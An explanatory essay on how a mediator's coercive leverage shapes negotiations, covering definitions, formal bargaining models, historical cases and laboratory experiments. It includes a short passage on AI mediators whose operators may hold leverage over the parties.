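# How a Mediator's Coercive Power Shapes Negotiations Between Weaker Parties

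## What a mediator does, and what the power to coerce adds

In mediation, a third party helps disputants negotiate a settlement but leaves the decision to them. People use it for divorces, workplace quarrels, border disputes and civil wars. Suppose two small states disagree about how to share the income from a dam on their common river, and a great power that buys most of their exports offers to mediate. The great power alone sets its tariffs on those exports and can raise them at any time. Neither state has to sign an agreement, but if one walks out, its exports may face a new tariff.

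The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) defines mediation as helping two or more parties, with their consent, to reach agreements acceptable to all of them. The model provisions for investment disputes from UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on international trade law, describe a mediator as a third person "lacking the authority to impose a solution". An arbitrator has that authority. In *International Mediation*, the political scientists Zartman and Touval (1985) explain that parties to an arbitration commit in advance to accept a verdict, while parties to a mediation make no such commitment to accept the mediator's ideas.

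The United Nations notes that parties to a mediation may consent to discuss a few issues before they accept a wider process, and may withdraw their consent later, especially when one side splits internally. A mediator with power over the parties can therefore put pressure on them when they decide whether to join the talks, whether to stay and whether to sign.

In the United States, the professional *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), issued by the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, require a "voluntary, uncoerced decision" from each party about both the process and the result. A mediator may not undermine that decision to raise settlement rates, or because a court or the press wants a deal. The great power in the example could hardly mediate under these rules.

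### Three styles of mediation

Researchers usually sort what mediators do into facilitation, formulation and manipulation. A mediator who only facilitates hosts the talks and carries information. Zartman and Touval compare this role to a telephone wire. It matters most when a government is willing to concede something but cannot risk being seen offering it to an enemy.

In formulation, the mediator also drafts and proposes terms. In the Rhodesian negotiations of 1979, which led to majority rule in what became Zimbabwe, the British foreign secretary Lord Carrington proposed a deal that combined each side's chief demand. The white government's party wanted a constitution, and the African nationalists wanted a free and fair election. The proposal did not depend on payments or threats to be useful.

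In this literature, manipulation means using leverage and does not imply deceit. Leverage is the mediator's ability to change what the parties gain or lose by agreeing or refusing. Zartman and Touval describe how it turns two-sided talks into a triangle, because the mediator could at any point side with one party against the other. They add that a mediator who wants a negotiated end may have to strengthen the losing side for a while, so that neither side can win outright and both still need the mediator.

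Beardsley (2013) notes in *Using the Right Tool for the Job* that the styles can occur together, and a single envoy may both carry messages and threaten sanctions. Most private mediators never make such threats. For *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professionals who handle workplace, family, business and small-claims disputes. These mediators rely on persuasion and trust, and many judge their success by whether the parties can talk civilly again, since they cannot enforce an agreement. Some of those in business and small-claims work are more directive, which the researchers attribute to these mediators' ties to courts.

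### Where leverage comes from

Suppose the dam earns 100 million a year. If the quarrel goes on, each small state expects to get 40 million, with the remaining 20 million lost to idle turbines. A party's outside option is what it gets without an agreement, so here it is 40 million for each state. The bargaining range is the set of terms that every party prefers to its outside option. In this case, the first state gets between 40 and 60 million, and the second gets the rest.

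Now the great power threatens to tax each state 15 million a year if the talks fail. Each state's outside option falls to 25 million, and the range of possible settlements widens to between 25 and 75 million for the first state. If it threatens only the first state, the range is 25 to 60 million, and every settlement this adds gives the first state less than any settlement possible without the threat.

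A reward can widen the range just as far. If the great power promises each state 15 million a year for as long as it keeps an agreement, a government that used to hold out for 40 million will settle for 25 million plus the reward. The range is again 25 to 75. But a state that turns down the reward is as well off as it was before the mediator arrived, while a state that defies the tariff threat ends up 15 million poorer. Whether this difference determines which agreements are voluntary is a question for the philosophy of coercion, and the answer is less obvious than it may seem.

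Mediators have different kinds of leverage. The most direct is force, as when NATO bombed Serb positions in Bosnia while the American envoy Richard Holbrooke pushed for the Dayton Accords. Mediators can also offer or withhold money. Henry Kissinger, then US secretary of state, offered economic aid to Rhodesia's white settlers, while the Organization of American States and the Inter-American Development Bank told quarrelling Latin American governments that they would receive no development funds until they settled.

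A group that must disband its forces under an agreement may refuse terms it likes because it expects its enemy to attack once it is weak. A mediator can remove this obstacle by guaranteeing to punish violations. Information can also influence the parties by changing what they expect from fighting on or from a settlement. Beardsley doubts how much information can do by itself, since mediators often struggle to learn anything the disputants do not already know, or to make them believe it.

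A mediator can also draw on its ties to the parties. Washington accepted Algeria as mediator in the crisis over the American hostages in Tehran in 1980 and 1981 because Algeria had access to people close to Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's leader. Algeria had little means of threatening or paying the United States.

Zartman and Touval instead classify leverage by what makes the parties susceptible to it. The parties may need a solution that only the mediator can provide, fear that the mediator will back the other side, or want side payments that the mediator can offer or withhold. On this view, leverage depends on the parties as much as on the mediator's resources, so a tariff threat gives a mediator no leverage over a state that can sell its goods elsewhere. In their cases, the most important source of leverage is the parties' need for a solution. When the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin mediated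 between India and Pakistan at Tashkent in 1966, he used this need by threatening to call off the talks.

Although they treat mediation as power politics, they also see limits to what power can do. A mediator that suspends aid or trade loses a channel of influence. Punishment breeds resentment, and a party punished too much may stop accepting the mediator. Rewards run out, and a mediator that has staked its reputation on success may want the agreement more than the parties do, which weakens its bargaining position. The argument rests on eight case studies. Because most of them ended in some kind of agreement, these cases are better evidence of how leverage works than of how often it succeeds.

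Reid (2017), in *Finding a Peace that Lasts*, objects to equating leverage with material power. She distinguishes between capability leverage, which comes from economic resources and power, and credibility leverage, which comes from historical and cultural ties that give a mediator knowledge of the conflict. She finds that in civil wars, capability leverage helps produce short-term success, while credibility leverage helps produce lasting peace. Peace Science Digest's *Types of mediator leverage and the strength of peace agreements* illustrates the difference by comparing a powerful country's foreign ministry, which can offer rewards and threaten punishments, with a small organisation that knows the conflict intimately.

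A former colonial power might well have both kinds of leverage. The distinction is useful, but "credibility leverage" stretches the meaning of "leverage". Knowing a country's history helps a mediator find terms the parties can accept and gives them a reason to believe the mediator, but it does not by itself make refusal worse for them. Finding that credibility leverage works therefore does not show that coercion works.

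### Impartiality, neutrality and legitimacy

Impartiality means treating the parties even-handedly, and bias means failing to do so. Neutrality means having no stake in the terms. Legitimacy is the mediator's accepted right to play its role, which is separate from its ability to compel.

A mediator can be impartial, neutral or legitimate without being the other two. The great power would be impartial if it gave both delegations equal time and threatened both with the same tariff. It would still not be neutral if it wanted cheap electricity from the dam for its own mines, or legitimate if it had appointed itself mediator over the protests of both governments. If it instead forced a foreign engineer on the two states, he would be neutral if he had no stake in the income from the dam, but he would lack legitimacy, and he would not be impartial if he bullied one delegation because he disliked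 its leader. The chairman of a regional organisation may be legitimate, because both states signed the charter that gives him the right to mediate, and still favour an old ally and hope to buy the electricity himself, which would make him neither impartial nor neutral.

Official usage does not always separate impartiality from neutrality as clearly as the definitions above. The United Nations says impartiality is "not synonymous with neutrality", because its mediators have a mandate to uphold certain principles whatever the parties want. But it also counts having no material interest in the outcome as part of impartiality, while those definitions make it part of neutrality.

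A mediator's bias toward one side can make it attractive to the other. Pakistan accepted Soviet mediation at Tashkent although Moscow was close to India. According to Zartman and Touval, Pakistan judged that the Soviet Union was close enough to India to bring it into an agreement, and worried enough about Pakistan's growing friendship with China to want better relations with Pakistan. Similarly, African suspicions that Britain and the United States sympathised with the white Rhodesians made British and American mediation look more promising, because a friend of the white government might be able to secure its agreement. A party that accepts a mediator for such reasons expects to gain something, but may not think the mediator has any right to the role.

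### Pressure without a stated threat

Suppose the great power never mentions tariffs, but both small states remember that a year earlier it raised them on another country for walking out of talks the great power was hosting. This is implicit coercion, in which the parties expect the stronger actor to react badly to a refusal and behave accordingly. Zartman and Touval see the same pressure when governments decide whether to accept mediation. A government that expects little from mediation may still agree to it because refusing could damage its relations with the would-be mediator.

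An unstated threat can be harder to deal with than a stated one. If the mediating great power announces a 15 million tax on whoever leaves, each government can compare that sum with the terms on the table and judge whether the great power would impose it. If the great power says nothing, the governments have to guess, and a cautious one may concede more than the mediator would have demanded. The great power may not intend this pressure. It would also struggle to remove it, since a promise not to retaliate is easy to make and the parties may not believe it.

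Implicit coercion is also hard to study. Beardsley defines leverage to include inducements that are "either explicit or implicit", which seems right. But a researcher working from public records will find an announced sanction far more easily than the fear of one, and may well classify talks as facilitation when the parties were afraid to leave them.

Someone other than the mediator may hold the power to punish. The United Nations advises its mediators to avoid association with punitive measures that others take against the parties, but it also accepts that a mediator can sometimes make good use of incentives and disincentives that others offer. Doing both is difficult, because once a mediator has cited someone else's sanctions as a reason to settle, the parties have grounds to associate the mediator with those sanctions.

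The mediator and the holder of power may also be separate when the mediator is an AI. An AI mediator may be far more able than the parties. It might read every document, estimate each side's outside option and draft hundreds of settlements before a delegation has finished reading one. This would greatly enlarge what a mediator can do by formulation and information, but it would not in itself give the mediator leverage. The leverage may lie with the company or government that operates the system, which may also control the parties' access to markets, money or computing. Garcia Ayala and colleagues, who consider AI agents as aids to human mediators, argue that an agent has to decide whether to put first the values of the mediator, the parties, the host institution or the paying client. Any ranking will disadvantage someone. In the dam dispute, the paying client would be the great power, and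 the two small states would have to wonder whether what they told the software in confidence would reach the people who set the tariff.

### Four outcomes to keep apart

Whether coercive mediation works depends on which result counts as success. The simplest is a signed agreement, which a tariff threat can clearly help produce by widening the range of terms the parties will accept.

A second result is the terms of the agreement. A 50-50 split and a 25-75 split both count as one signed agreement, although the state that gets 50 in the first and 25 in the second will hardly see them as the same success. In *Mediating International Crises*, Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues (2003) therefore looked at compromise as well as agreement.

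A mediator may secure an agreement that does not last. The Western powers' plan for Namibia in 1978 collapsed as soon as the parties had agreed to it. An agreement is self-enforcing if each party prefers to keep it without outside pressure. In the dam dispute, if the first state signed for 25 million under the tariff threat, it has a reason to comply only while the threat stands. When the great power loses interest, that state's outside option goes back up to 40 million, and it gains by reopening the dispute. A split of 50 and 50 would survive the mediator's departure. Some evidence from international crises suggests that this distinction matters in practice. Beardsley, Quinn and colleagues (2006) found that manipulation had the strongest effect on formal agreement, while facilitation had the strongest effect on lasting reductions in tension.

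Finally, we can ask whether the parties accepted the agreement voluntarily, meaning that nobody secured their acceptance by wrongful pressure, by deception or by removing the acceptable alternatives. Researchers rarely measure this directly. Wilkenfeld and colleagues recorded how satisfied the parties were, but a government can be satisfied with a deal it had no real chance to refuse, or resent one it accepted freely. Durability is not a reliable measure either, since fear may keep the weaker party in an agreement for decades.

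A selection effect distorts comparisons of mediators on any of these results, because powerful and weak mediators enter different conflicts. If great powers take on the bloodiest wars, their agreements may collapse more often even where their pressure did no harm.

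## Formal models of mediation with and without enforcement power

In the dam dispute, each state could work out what it would get without an agreement. Governments on the edge of war often have different estimates of this because they disagree about who would win. Suppose A and B both claim a territory worth 1, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. A thinks it would win with probability 0.8, so it expects 0.7 from war and will not settle for less. B thinks it would win with probability 0.6, so it expects 0.5 from war and will concede at most 0.5. No division of the territory is acceptable to both, even though a war would leave them only 0.8 in total.

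### A penalty for refusing

Now a powerful mediator announces that it will impose a penalty of 0.15 on each side if the talks fail. War is then worth 0.55 to A and 0.35 to B, so B will concede up to 0.65. Both sides prefer any division that gives A between 0.55 and 0.65 to war, and they agree on 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B.

The penalties must total at least 0.2 to close the gap between A's demand and B's best offer. In general, they must total at least the difference between the two estimates of A's chances (here 0.4) minus the combined cost of war (here 0.2). The parties must also believe the threat. If they see only an even chance that the mediator will carry it out, each counts its penalty as 0.075, and the total of 0.15 is too small to produce a deal.

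Suppose the agreement holds for two years and the mediator then withdraws its threat. If the parties' beliefs have not changed, A has 0.6 and again expects 0.7 from war, while B has 0.4 and expects 0.5, so both prefer war. If both have instead come to put A's chance of winning at 0.6, A expects 0.5 from war and B expects 0.3, so both prefer the agreement. The threat gives them time to revise their beliefs, but it gives them no new evidence of who is stronger, and it prevents the fighting that might have provided some.

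The mediator could instead threaten A alone with a penalty of 0.3. A would then accept as little as 0.4, and B would still concede no more than 0.5, so A would get between 0.4 and 0.5. If the mediator threatened B alone, A would get between 0.7 and 0.8. The total penalty and the width of the range are the same as before, but the midpoint gives A 0.45 when A is threatened and 0.75 when B is. The mediator can therefore change the terms substantially by choosing whom to threaten, without proposing any terms.

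### What remains when the force leaves

*Conflict and Third Party Mediation* (Horne, 2013) models how different kinds of enforcement work in a war that has already begun. Each year, two governments choose whether to trust each other or fight. Suppose, for example, that each gains 2 from a year of peace and nothing from a year of war, while a government that attacks a trusting opponent gains 4 and its victim loses 2. Only patient governments prefer lasting peace to one successful attack, and neither government knows whether the other is patient.

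A patient government can show that it is patient by making a concession that an impatient one would not find worthwhile. If there is an even chance that the opponent is patient and will respond with trust, an impatient government expects to gain 2 by bluffing (half of 4), so a concession that lowers its payoff by 2 removes the incentive to bluff. Two patient governments can make peace this way without a mediator, but each must bear the loss from its own concession, and a government that concedes to an impatient enemy gets no peace in return.

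Horne then added mediators with different powers. A mediator who only carries messages changes nothing. A mediator who can enforce promised concessions helps if those concessions hurt impatient governments more than patient ones, as stopping border raids might. If a concession means a loss of 2 for an impatient government but only 1 for a patient one, the patient government can prove it is patient while losing half as much. A mediator who can also punish attacks in the first years of peace helps even more.

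Peacekeepers who make fighting impossible produce the best results while they stay, if we ignore their cost. But they ask for no concessions, so neither government learns what kind of opponent it has. If either government is impatient, the war resumes when the peacekeepers leave. By this reasoning, pressure is more likely to produce lasting peace if it makes the parties reveal their intentions through their actions. Horne's model offers one explanation for why, in international crises, manipulation did more for formal agreements than for lasting reductions in tension.

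### A mediator that can only make proposals

In *Mediation and Peace* (2015), Hörner, Morelli and Squintani asked how much a mediator can achieve without the power to punish, pay or enforce. They used mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which rules get people to reveal what they know. In their model, each of two sides is either strong or weak and knows only its own strength.

Suppose that war shrinks the prize from 1 to 0.7, and that each side is equally likely to be strong or weak. If two equally matched sides fight, each expects 0.35. If a strong side fights a weak one, the strong side always wins and takes the whole 0.7. A strong side will therefore reject an equal split, which gives it 0.5, because it expects 0.525 from war, the average of 0.7 against a weak opponent and 0.35 against a strong one.

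If the mediator offered more to sides that said they were strong and made peace every time, every weak side would claim to be strong. The mediator therefore first announces a rule for responding to the sides' reports. Each side then reports its strength in private, and the mediator either proposes a split or walks out, which leads to war. Either side may reject a proposal and fight.

The table applies the formulas of Hörner and colleagues to these numbers. It compares the best rule for a mediator with the best rule for an arbitrator and with the best result the two sides can reach by honestly telling each other how strong they are.

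| Pair | Share of cases | Mediator | Arbitrator | Direct talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 1/4 | Equal split | Equal split | Equal split |
| One strong, one weak | 1/2 | 0.7 to the strong side with probability 5/8, otherwise an equal split | 0.625 to the strong side | 0.7 to the strong side |
| Both strong | 1/4 | Equal split half the time, otherwise war | Equal split half the time, otherwise war | Equal split one time in five, otherwise war |
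| Chance of peace | | 7/8 | 7/8 | 4/5 |

A weak side gains nothing by lying to this mediator, because its expected payoff is 0.4375 whether it tells the truth or claims to be strong. Claiming to be strong raises its average payoff against weak opponents from 0.5 to 0.625. But half the time that it meets a strong opponent, the mediator walks out and the weak side loses a war.

A strong side will accept an equal split from this mediator because it cannot tell from the offer whether its opponent is weak or strong. Of every 16 strong sides, 8 meet a weak opponent, and the mediator offers 3 of these an equal split. The other 8 meet a strong opponent, and 4 of these get the same offer. A strong side that is offered an equal split therefore has a 3/7 chance of facing a weak opponent. Fighting would bring it 0.7 against a weak opponent and 0.35 against a strong one, for an expected payoff of 3/7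 × 0.7 + 4/7 × 0.35 = 0.5, the same as the equal split.

This concealment lets the mediator match the arbitrator. An arbitrator can award a strong side 0.625 against a weak one and enforce the award, even though the strong side now knows it could have won 0.7. A mediator cannot do this, because a strong side that knows its opponent is weak will refuse anything below 0.7. But by offering 0.7 in some cases and 0.5 in others, the mediator gives strong sides 0.625 on average, and they accept both offers.

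In direct talks, a weak side that admits it is weak always ends up with 0.3 against a strong opponent. This makes bluffing more tempting, so talks between two sides that claim to be strong have to fail more often. With these war payoffs, the mediator improves on direct talks only if the probability of being strong lies between 0.4 and 4/7. Below 0.4, honest direct talks do as well as the mediator, and above 4/7, strong sides fear each other enough to accept an equal split without help.

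Horne objects that this mediator works by deceiving the parties, and doubts that anyone would hire it. The charge of deception seems too strong, because the parties know the rule in advance, the mediator tells them nothing false, and a strong side that receives an equal split judges its chances correctly. Horne's worry about legitimacy is harder to dismiss. Under some versions of the rule, two weak parties in identical positions can get unequal shares, and a loser who sees only the outcome may well suspect favouritism. The parties must also trust the mediator to follow a rule that they cannot check from a single case. Researchers have since tested the mechanism on people in the laboratory.

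### The commitment to quit

When both sides report that they are strong, the mediator knows that each expects 0.35 from war and would accept an equal split. Yet the rule requires it to walk out half the time. If it always proposed the equal split, a weak side could raise its expected share from 0.4375 to 0.5625 by claiming to be strong, and the mediator could no longer trust the reports. Walking out causes some wars that the mediator could have prevented, but it keeps weak sides honest in other disputes.

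Hörner and colleagues show that the mediator's advantage over direct talks depends on this commitment. If the mediator always makes peace, reports of strength and weakness must bring the same average share, or every side would send whichever report brought more. That share can be at most half, but a strong side expects 0.525 from war. The mediator then does no better than direct talks. An arbitrator who always imposes peace does even worse, because strong sides refuse to take part.

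In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2003) doubts that a real mediator could keep such a commitment, since a mediator who wants peace will not deliberately cause a war after learning how to prevent it. Powerful mediators that have staked their reputation on a settlement may find the commitment especially hard to keep.

In reply to such doubts, Hörner and colleagues examined 134 attempts to mediate disputes between states. They counted a mediator as having quit if an attempt failed and the mediator did not try again with the same two parties for at least ten years. Mediators quit after about 42 per cent of failures. Parties also kept turning to mediators with a record of quitting, who handled 116 of the 134 attempts. This shows that mediators do leave, but it is weak evidence of commitment, because the measure also counts mediators who lost interest or were not invited back, and it does not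 show that any of them had announced in advance when they would leave.

Their case study of Kofi Annan, the former UN secretary-general, is more informative. When Annan mediated in Kenya after the disputed election of December 2007, he first persuaded other governments to back his talks and not start rival ones. He warned the parties that he would not stay forever, suspended the talks when they stalled, and named a possible successor whom the president's party disliked. The parties then negotiated with more urgency. In Syria, where outside powers armed both sides, he lacked such united support, and he resigned when the violence grew.

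Annan left or threatened to leave because the parties would not cooperate, whereas the mediator in the model also leaves parties who have done everything asked of them. Annan's threat worked partly because he had closed off the alternatives. Like Kosygin at Tashkent, he drew leverage from the parties' need for a solution.

### Enforcement is not the same as leverage

Hörner and colleagues conclude that good management of information can make "enforcement power entirely redundant". Coercion may still matter, however, because the arbitrator in their model can bind the parties only after they have agreed to take part and, unlike a mediator with leverage, cannot punish them for staying away.

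Suppose a mediator imposes a penalty of 0.025 on each side if they go to war. A strong side that knows nothing about its opponent now expects 0.5 from fighting, down from 0.525, and will accept an equal split. The mediator can propose this split to everyone without asking any questions, and peace becomes certain. This small threat prevents more war than the best possible use of information. It also raises a weak side's expected share from 0.4375 to 0.5, while the strong lose.

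Agreements reached under a mediator's threat are less durable, because once the threat lapses, a strong side again expects 0.525 from war and has only 0.5 from the agreement. A mediator without leverage never proposes a split that a party would rather fight than accept, given what it knows at the time, so its agreements are self-enforcing as long as the parties learn nothing new. Even these agreements could break down if a strong side that accepted an equal split later discovered that its opponent was weak.

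### When the parties hide what war would cost them

Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, find no such benefit from mediation when each side hides how much a war would cost it. In a version of their example, country 1 would win a war with probability 0.4, and war would cost it 0.1. Country 1 makes a single offer to country 2, whose cost of war is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. Country 2 therefore expects a payoff from fighting of 0.5 if its cost is low and 0.1 if its cost is high.

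Country 1 can keep half of the prize and be sure of peace, or it can demand 0.9 of the prize, which country 2 will accept only if its costs of war are high. Country 1 would then get 0.9 half the time and a war worth 0.3 otherwise, an average of 0.6. This is more than the 0.5 it could keep in peace, so it demands 0.9, and war breaks out half the time.

Suppose a mediator asks country 2 about its costs and passes the answer on. If its costs are high, country 2 gets 0.1 by telling the truth and 0.5 by lying, so it lies. If the mediator keeps the answer to itself, country 2 has no reason to lie, but country 1 learns nothing and gambles as before. Fey and Ramsay prove that, in a wide class of bargaining games, if a mediator learns only what the parties choose to tell it and cannot change their payoffs, the parties can reach every outcome of the mediated talks by talking directly.

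The parties hide their strength in the model of Hörner and colleagues and their costs of war in the other paper. A strong side needs to know its opponent's strength to judge whether a war is worth fighting, so a mediator can influence it by concealing that strength. But a side that knows its own costs and its chance of winning already knows what war is worth to it, so concealing the opponent's costs cannot change its mind.

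Fey and Ramsay acknowledge that a mediator may help if it has its own information. In 1990, during a crisis between India and Pakistan, the American envoy Robert Gates shared findings from US intelligence and war games with both governments to show them that neither would gain from war. Satellites and war games can reveal a lot about military strength but much less about how many casualties a leader would tolerate.

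Leverage does not depend on any of this. If a mediator threatened both countries with a penalty of 0.12 for war, country 1 would make the safe offer, because it could keep 0.62 with certainty, while its gamble would be worth only 0.59. Country 2 would accept the remaining 0.38 whatever its costs. Once the threat ended, however, country 2 would prefer a war worth 0.5 if its costs were low.

Fey and Ramsay call an agreement "voluntary" if each country can always choose war instead. This is a weak standard, because if we applied it to a mediator with leverage, an agreement would count as voluntary even when a country signed because the mediator had threatened to ruin it if it fought.

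### Does a biased mediator have more credibility?

A mediator that has its own information still has to persuade the parties to believe it. During the Falklands crisis of 1982, the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Kydd argues that Galtieri had good reason to ignore it, because Haig sympathised with Britain and would have said the same thing if Britain had been bluffing.

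In Kydd's 2003 model, a neutral mediator who only wants peace also has trouble being believed. If the mediator tells one side that its opponent is ready to fight, that side offers more and war becomes less likely. Saying that the opponent is weak has the opposite effect. The mediator is therefore tempted to call every opponent dangerous, so neither side believes the warning. A mediator who favours the listener wants it to concede as little as possible and would say if the opponent were weak, so the listener can believe this mediator's advice to concede. The favouritism must have a limit, though, because a mediator who disliked concessions more than the listener did would call every opponent weak.

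In Kydd's example of success, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević in June 1999 to accept NATO's terms over Kosovo. Russia was close to Serbia, so its warning of a NATO ground invasion was credible. But NATO had been bombing Serbia for more than two months, and Kydd acknowledges a rival account in which Russia no longer shared Serbia's aims and the threat of invasion mattered little. The case at least shows that coercion and credibility can come from different actors.

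A 2006 model by Robert Rauchhaus leads to the opposite conclusion. In it, both biased and impartial mediators can help, but impartial ones do better. Salamanca (2023), in *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution*, attributes the disagreement to different definitions of bias. Kydd considers a mediator biased if it ranks the possible settlements as one of the parties does, while Rauchhaus considers it biased if its favourite settlement lies outside the range between the two parties' favourites. A mediator who wants exactly what one party wants is therefore biased by Kydd's definition but not by Rauchhaus's, which explains much of the apparent contradiction.

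A mediator's credibility also depends on its task. Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, studied mediators who try to persuade two parties to trust each other. In a single round of talks, such a mediator is credible only if it cares about the issue, holds moderate views on it and is not too averse to conflict. Mediators who favour one side or want cooperation in all circumstances are not credible, although a wish to keep a reputation for honesty can make up for slight bias or indifference. So while favouring the listener makes a warning believable in Kydd's earlier model, it makes a mediator less credible when it has to vouch for both parties.

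Salamanca returned to a mediator who commits to a rule in advance and asked whom the rule should favour. In the model, rebels have private information about their strength, and a government decides what reforms to offer them. If the rebels are very likely to have a reason to lie, no mediator helps. If they are unlikely to have one, a mediator biased toward either side can help when the conflict of interest is mild, but only one biased toward the government can help when it is severe. In the severe case, any information that reaches the government hurts the rebels on average, so a mediator who wants to protect them will pass on nothing.

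In the milder conflicts, some rebels may accept the government's favoured mediator even though they would prefer their own. No one has threatened them, but refusing would hurt them because the government would conclude that they had something to hide.

None of these mediators can use force. Favretto (2009), in *Should Peacemakers Take Sides?*, modelled a major power that can, and found that settlements are likely when it is strongly biased or not biased at all. The parties are sure that a strongly biased power will fight to enforce an agreement, but they doubt that a mildly biased one will. In the territory example, such doubts matter because a penalty that the parties only half believe may be too small to open a bargaining range. An unbiased power succeeds by looking for terms that both sides can accept. Strong bias makes the threat more believable, but it does not make the terms fairer,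 because the power has every reason to threaten the side it dislikes.

### How the expected talks affect arming

The models so far treat the parties' strength as fixed. In *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2016) let each side decide beforehand whether to buy arms in secret. They found that direct talks make any given dispute less likely to end in war, but can encourage so much arming that the total risk of war rises. The kind of mediation Hörner and colleagues describe avoids this because its rule limits the reward for pretending to be strong, which also limits the reward for becoming strong.

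With the earlier numbers, a strong side expects 0.54 from direct talks and a weak side expects 0.4, so arms are worth 0.14. In mediation, a strong side expects 0.525 and a weak side expects 0.4375, so arms are worth only 0.0875. If arms cost 0.1 and half of all opponents are strong, a side gains by arming before direct talks but not before mediation.

Meirowitz and colleagues give their mediators no leverage. A mediator that used a penalty to secure equal splits would remove the reward for arming only if the penalty were large enough. The penalty of 0.025 worked because half of all sides were strong. If almost all sides were unarmed, one that armed in secret could expect nearly 0.7 from war, and only a penalty of about 0.2 would persuade it to accept half.

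### Interests and fear

The mediator in Hörner and colleagues' model wants to minimize war and does not care who gets the prize, but a great power often does. If it wanted B to keep the territory, it could propose splits that suit B, walk out only when doing so hurts A, and use A's confidential reports to decide where to press. The mechanism depends on secrecy, so A and B would see the proposals but not the reasons for them, and this would hide the abuse. Kydd and Favretto give their mediators preferences, but the mediator in Kydd's 2003 model cannot punish anyone, and neither paper studies how a powerful mediator would get parties who distrust it to reveal private information.

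These models also assume that the parties fear only war or a penalty that the mediator has openly attached to refusal. But a weak side that reports to a powerful mediator may worry that the mediator will exploit its weakness later, in another dispute or a trade negotiation, even if the mediator never intends to. The best rule leaves a weak side indifferent between honesty and lying, so even a slight fear would tip it toward lying. The mediator could restore honesty by walking out more often, but that would lead to more wars.

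Fear of the mediator also changes what a party's acceptance reveals. In the mechanism, a strong side that accepts an equal split shows that it does not expect to do better by fighting. Its acceptance no longer shows this if it fears the mediator's reaction to a refusal. The mediator may then believe that the agreement is self-enforcing when it depends on the mediator's presence. None of these models includes this implicit coercion.

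## Experiments with human negotiators

Experiments can test the models' assumption that people work out what an offer or a threat is worth and act accordingly. They also avoid the selection effect, because the experimenter randomly decides which disputes get a powerful third party. But most of the disputes are invented, and the stakes are small.

### A mediator who may later decide the case

McGillicuddy, Welton and Pruitt (1987), in *Third-Party Intervention*, ran an experiment with real disputes at a community mediation centre. They randomly assigned disputants and third parties to three procedures. In plain mediation, the hearing ended if the disputants failed to agree. In the second procedure, if they failed to agree, the mediator would become the arbitrator and decide the case. In the third, someone who had not attended the hearing would decide it.

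Disputants were less hostile and competitive, and did more problem solving, when the mediator might later judge them than when the mediator had no authority. Those who faced a separate arbitrator fell in between. The prospect of an imposed decision therefore seems to improve behaviour whoever makes the decision, and having the future judge in the room seems to improve it further. But mediators were less involved in the hearing when someone else would arbitrate, which may explain some of the difference between the two procedures that allowed arbitration.

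The disputants' good behaviour is harder to interpret, because someone who is polite to a future judge may be looking for a solution or may just want to make a good impression. Mediators were also more forceful when they could later arbitrate. A disputant who expects an unfavourable ruling may accept a poor offer to avoid it, much as the small states in the dam dispute might accept poor terms to avoid the tariff.

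Labour relations scholars had long argued over whether compulsory arbitration would undermine bargaining or whether the threat of intervention would make bargainers more eager to settle. In his dissertation, William Bigoness compared pairs who bargained alone with pairs who faced mediation, voluntary arbitration or compulsory arbitration, under high and low conflict. The pairs who bargained alone settled 11 contracts, more than the pairs under any form of intervention, and the pairs who faced mediation settled the fewest.

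This need not contradict the result from the mediation centre. Earlier research that Bigoness reviewed suggested that strong intervention works better when conflict is high, and people who take a real quarrel to a mediation centre have usually failed to settle it themselves. The two studies also measured different things, and a pair can behave better without signing more contracts.

One argument for giving a mediator power is that the mediator could then protect the weaker side. Ippolito and Pruitt (1990), in *Power Balancing in Mediation*, studied mediators who tried to do this by drawing out passive disputants and criticising aggressive ones. The mediators did not even out the power between the disputants. The stronger ones still did not get better agreements, so the weaker side did not seem to need the protection in these cases.

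### What third parties do with the power to impose a result

A manager who steps into a quarrel between two subordinates can impose a solution but does not have to. In *Intravention*, Conlon, Carnevale and Murnighan (1991) tested how people use this power. They asked 222 business students to help two managers, one in New York and one in Boston, settle a dispute over three issues. The students believed the managers were other participants, but both were scripted computer programs. Half the students were told that they were the managers' equals and could only make suggestions, and the rest that they were the managers' boss and could impose an outcome at any point in the eight rounds.

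If the managers met halfway on every issue, each got 120 points. But the issue that mattered most to New York mattered least to Boston, and vice versa, so each could get 160 by trading these two issues. Nobody told the students about this trade, although they could have found it by comparing the two managers' payoff tables.

The experimenters also varied what the students stood to gain. Some did best when the managers got 160 each, and others when each manager got only 80. A third group could do equally well from either settlement, and a fourth gained the same from any agreement. The students were paid in tickets for a lottery with one prize of $100 and four of $50.

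Of the 110 students who could impose a result, 72 (66 per cent) did so. They imposed 44 results when the managers were making small concessions and 28 when the managers were close to agreeing. The students' own incentives did not affect how often they intervened.

Only 32 of the 72 imposed results (44 per cent) gave both managers more than the 120 points available from meeting halfway. Another 19 split the difference on everything, and 13 favoured one manager over the other. The other 8 served the student at the expense of both managers, which is surprisingly few given Murnighan's prediction that third parties with this power would mainly serve themselves. Most of the disappointing results probably came from students who missed the trade or had no reason to look for it. Of the 32 good results, 25 came from students who gained when the managers did well.

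Patience may also have helped. Of the results imposed in the first four rounds, 37 per cent benefited both managers, compared with 57 per cent in the last four. But the students chose when to intervene, so those who waited may have been more careful people.

The power to impose a result also changed how the students saw the dispute. Those who had it thought an agreement was less likely and that the managers needed more help, although the managers made the same offers to everyone. These students were also more confident and thought their messages had more influence. When the managers conceded slowly, threats to impose a result made up 15 per cent of these students' messages, compared with 3 per cent for students who could not carry out such a threat. One student wrote, "Give on promotion or I will force your hand."

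When the managers were close to a simple compromise, only 19 per cent of the powerful students' proposals would have made both managers better off than meeting halfway, compared with 35 per cent of proposals from students without power. When the managers were far apart, 37 per cent of the powerful students' proposals would have done so, compared with 26 per cent of the others'. A mediator who can end a dispute at will may therefore put its effort into negotiations it expects to fail and neglect those that would settle anyway on mediocre terms.

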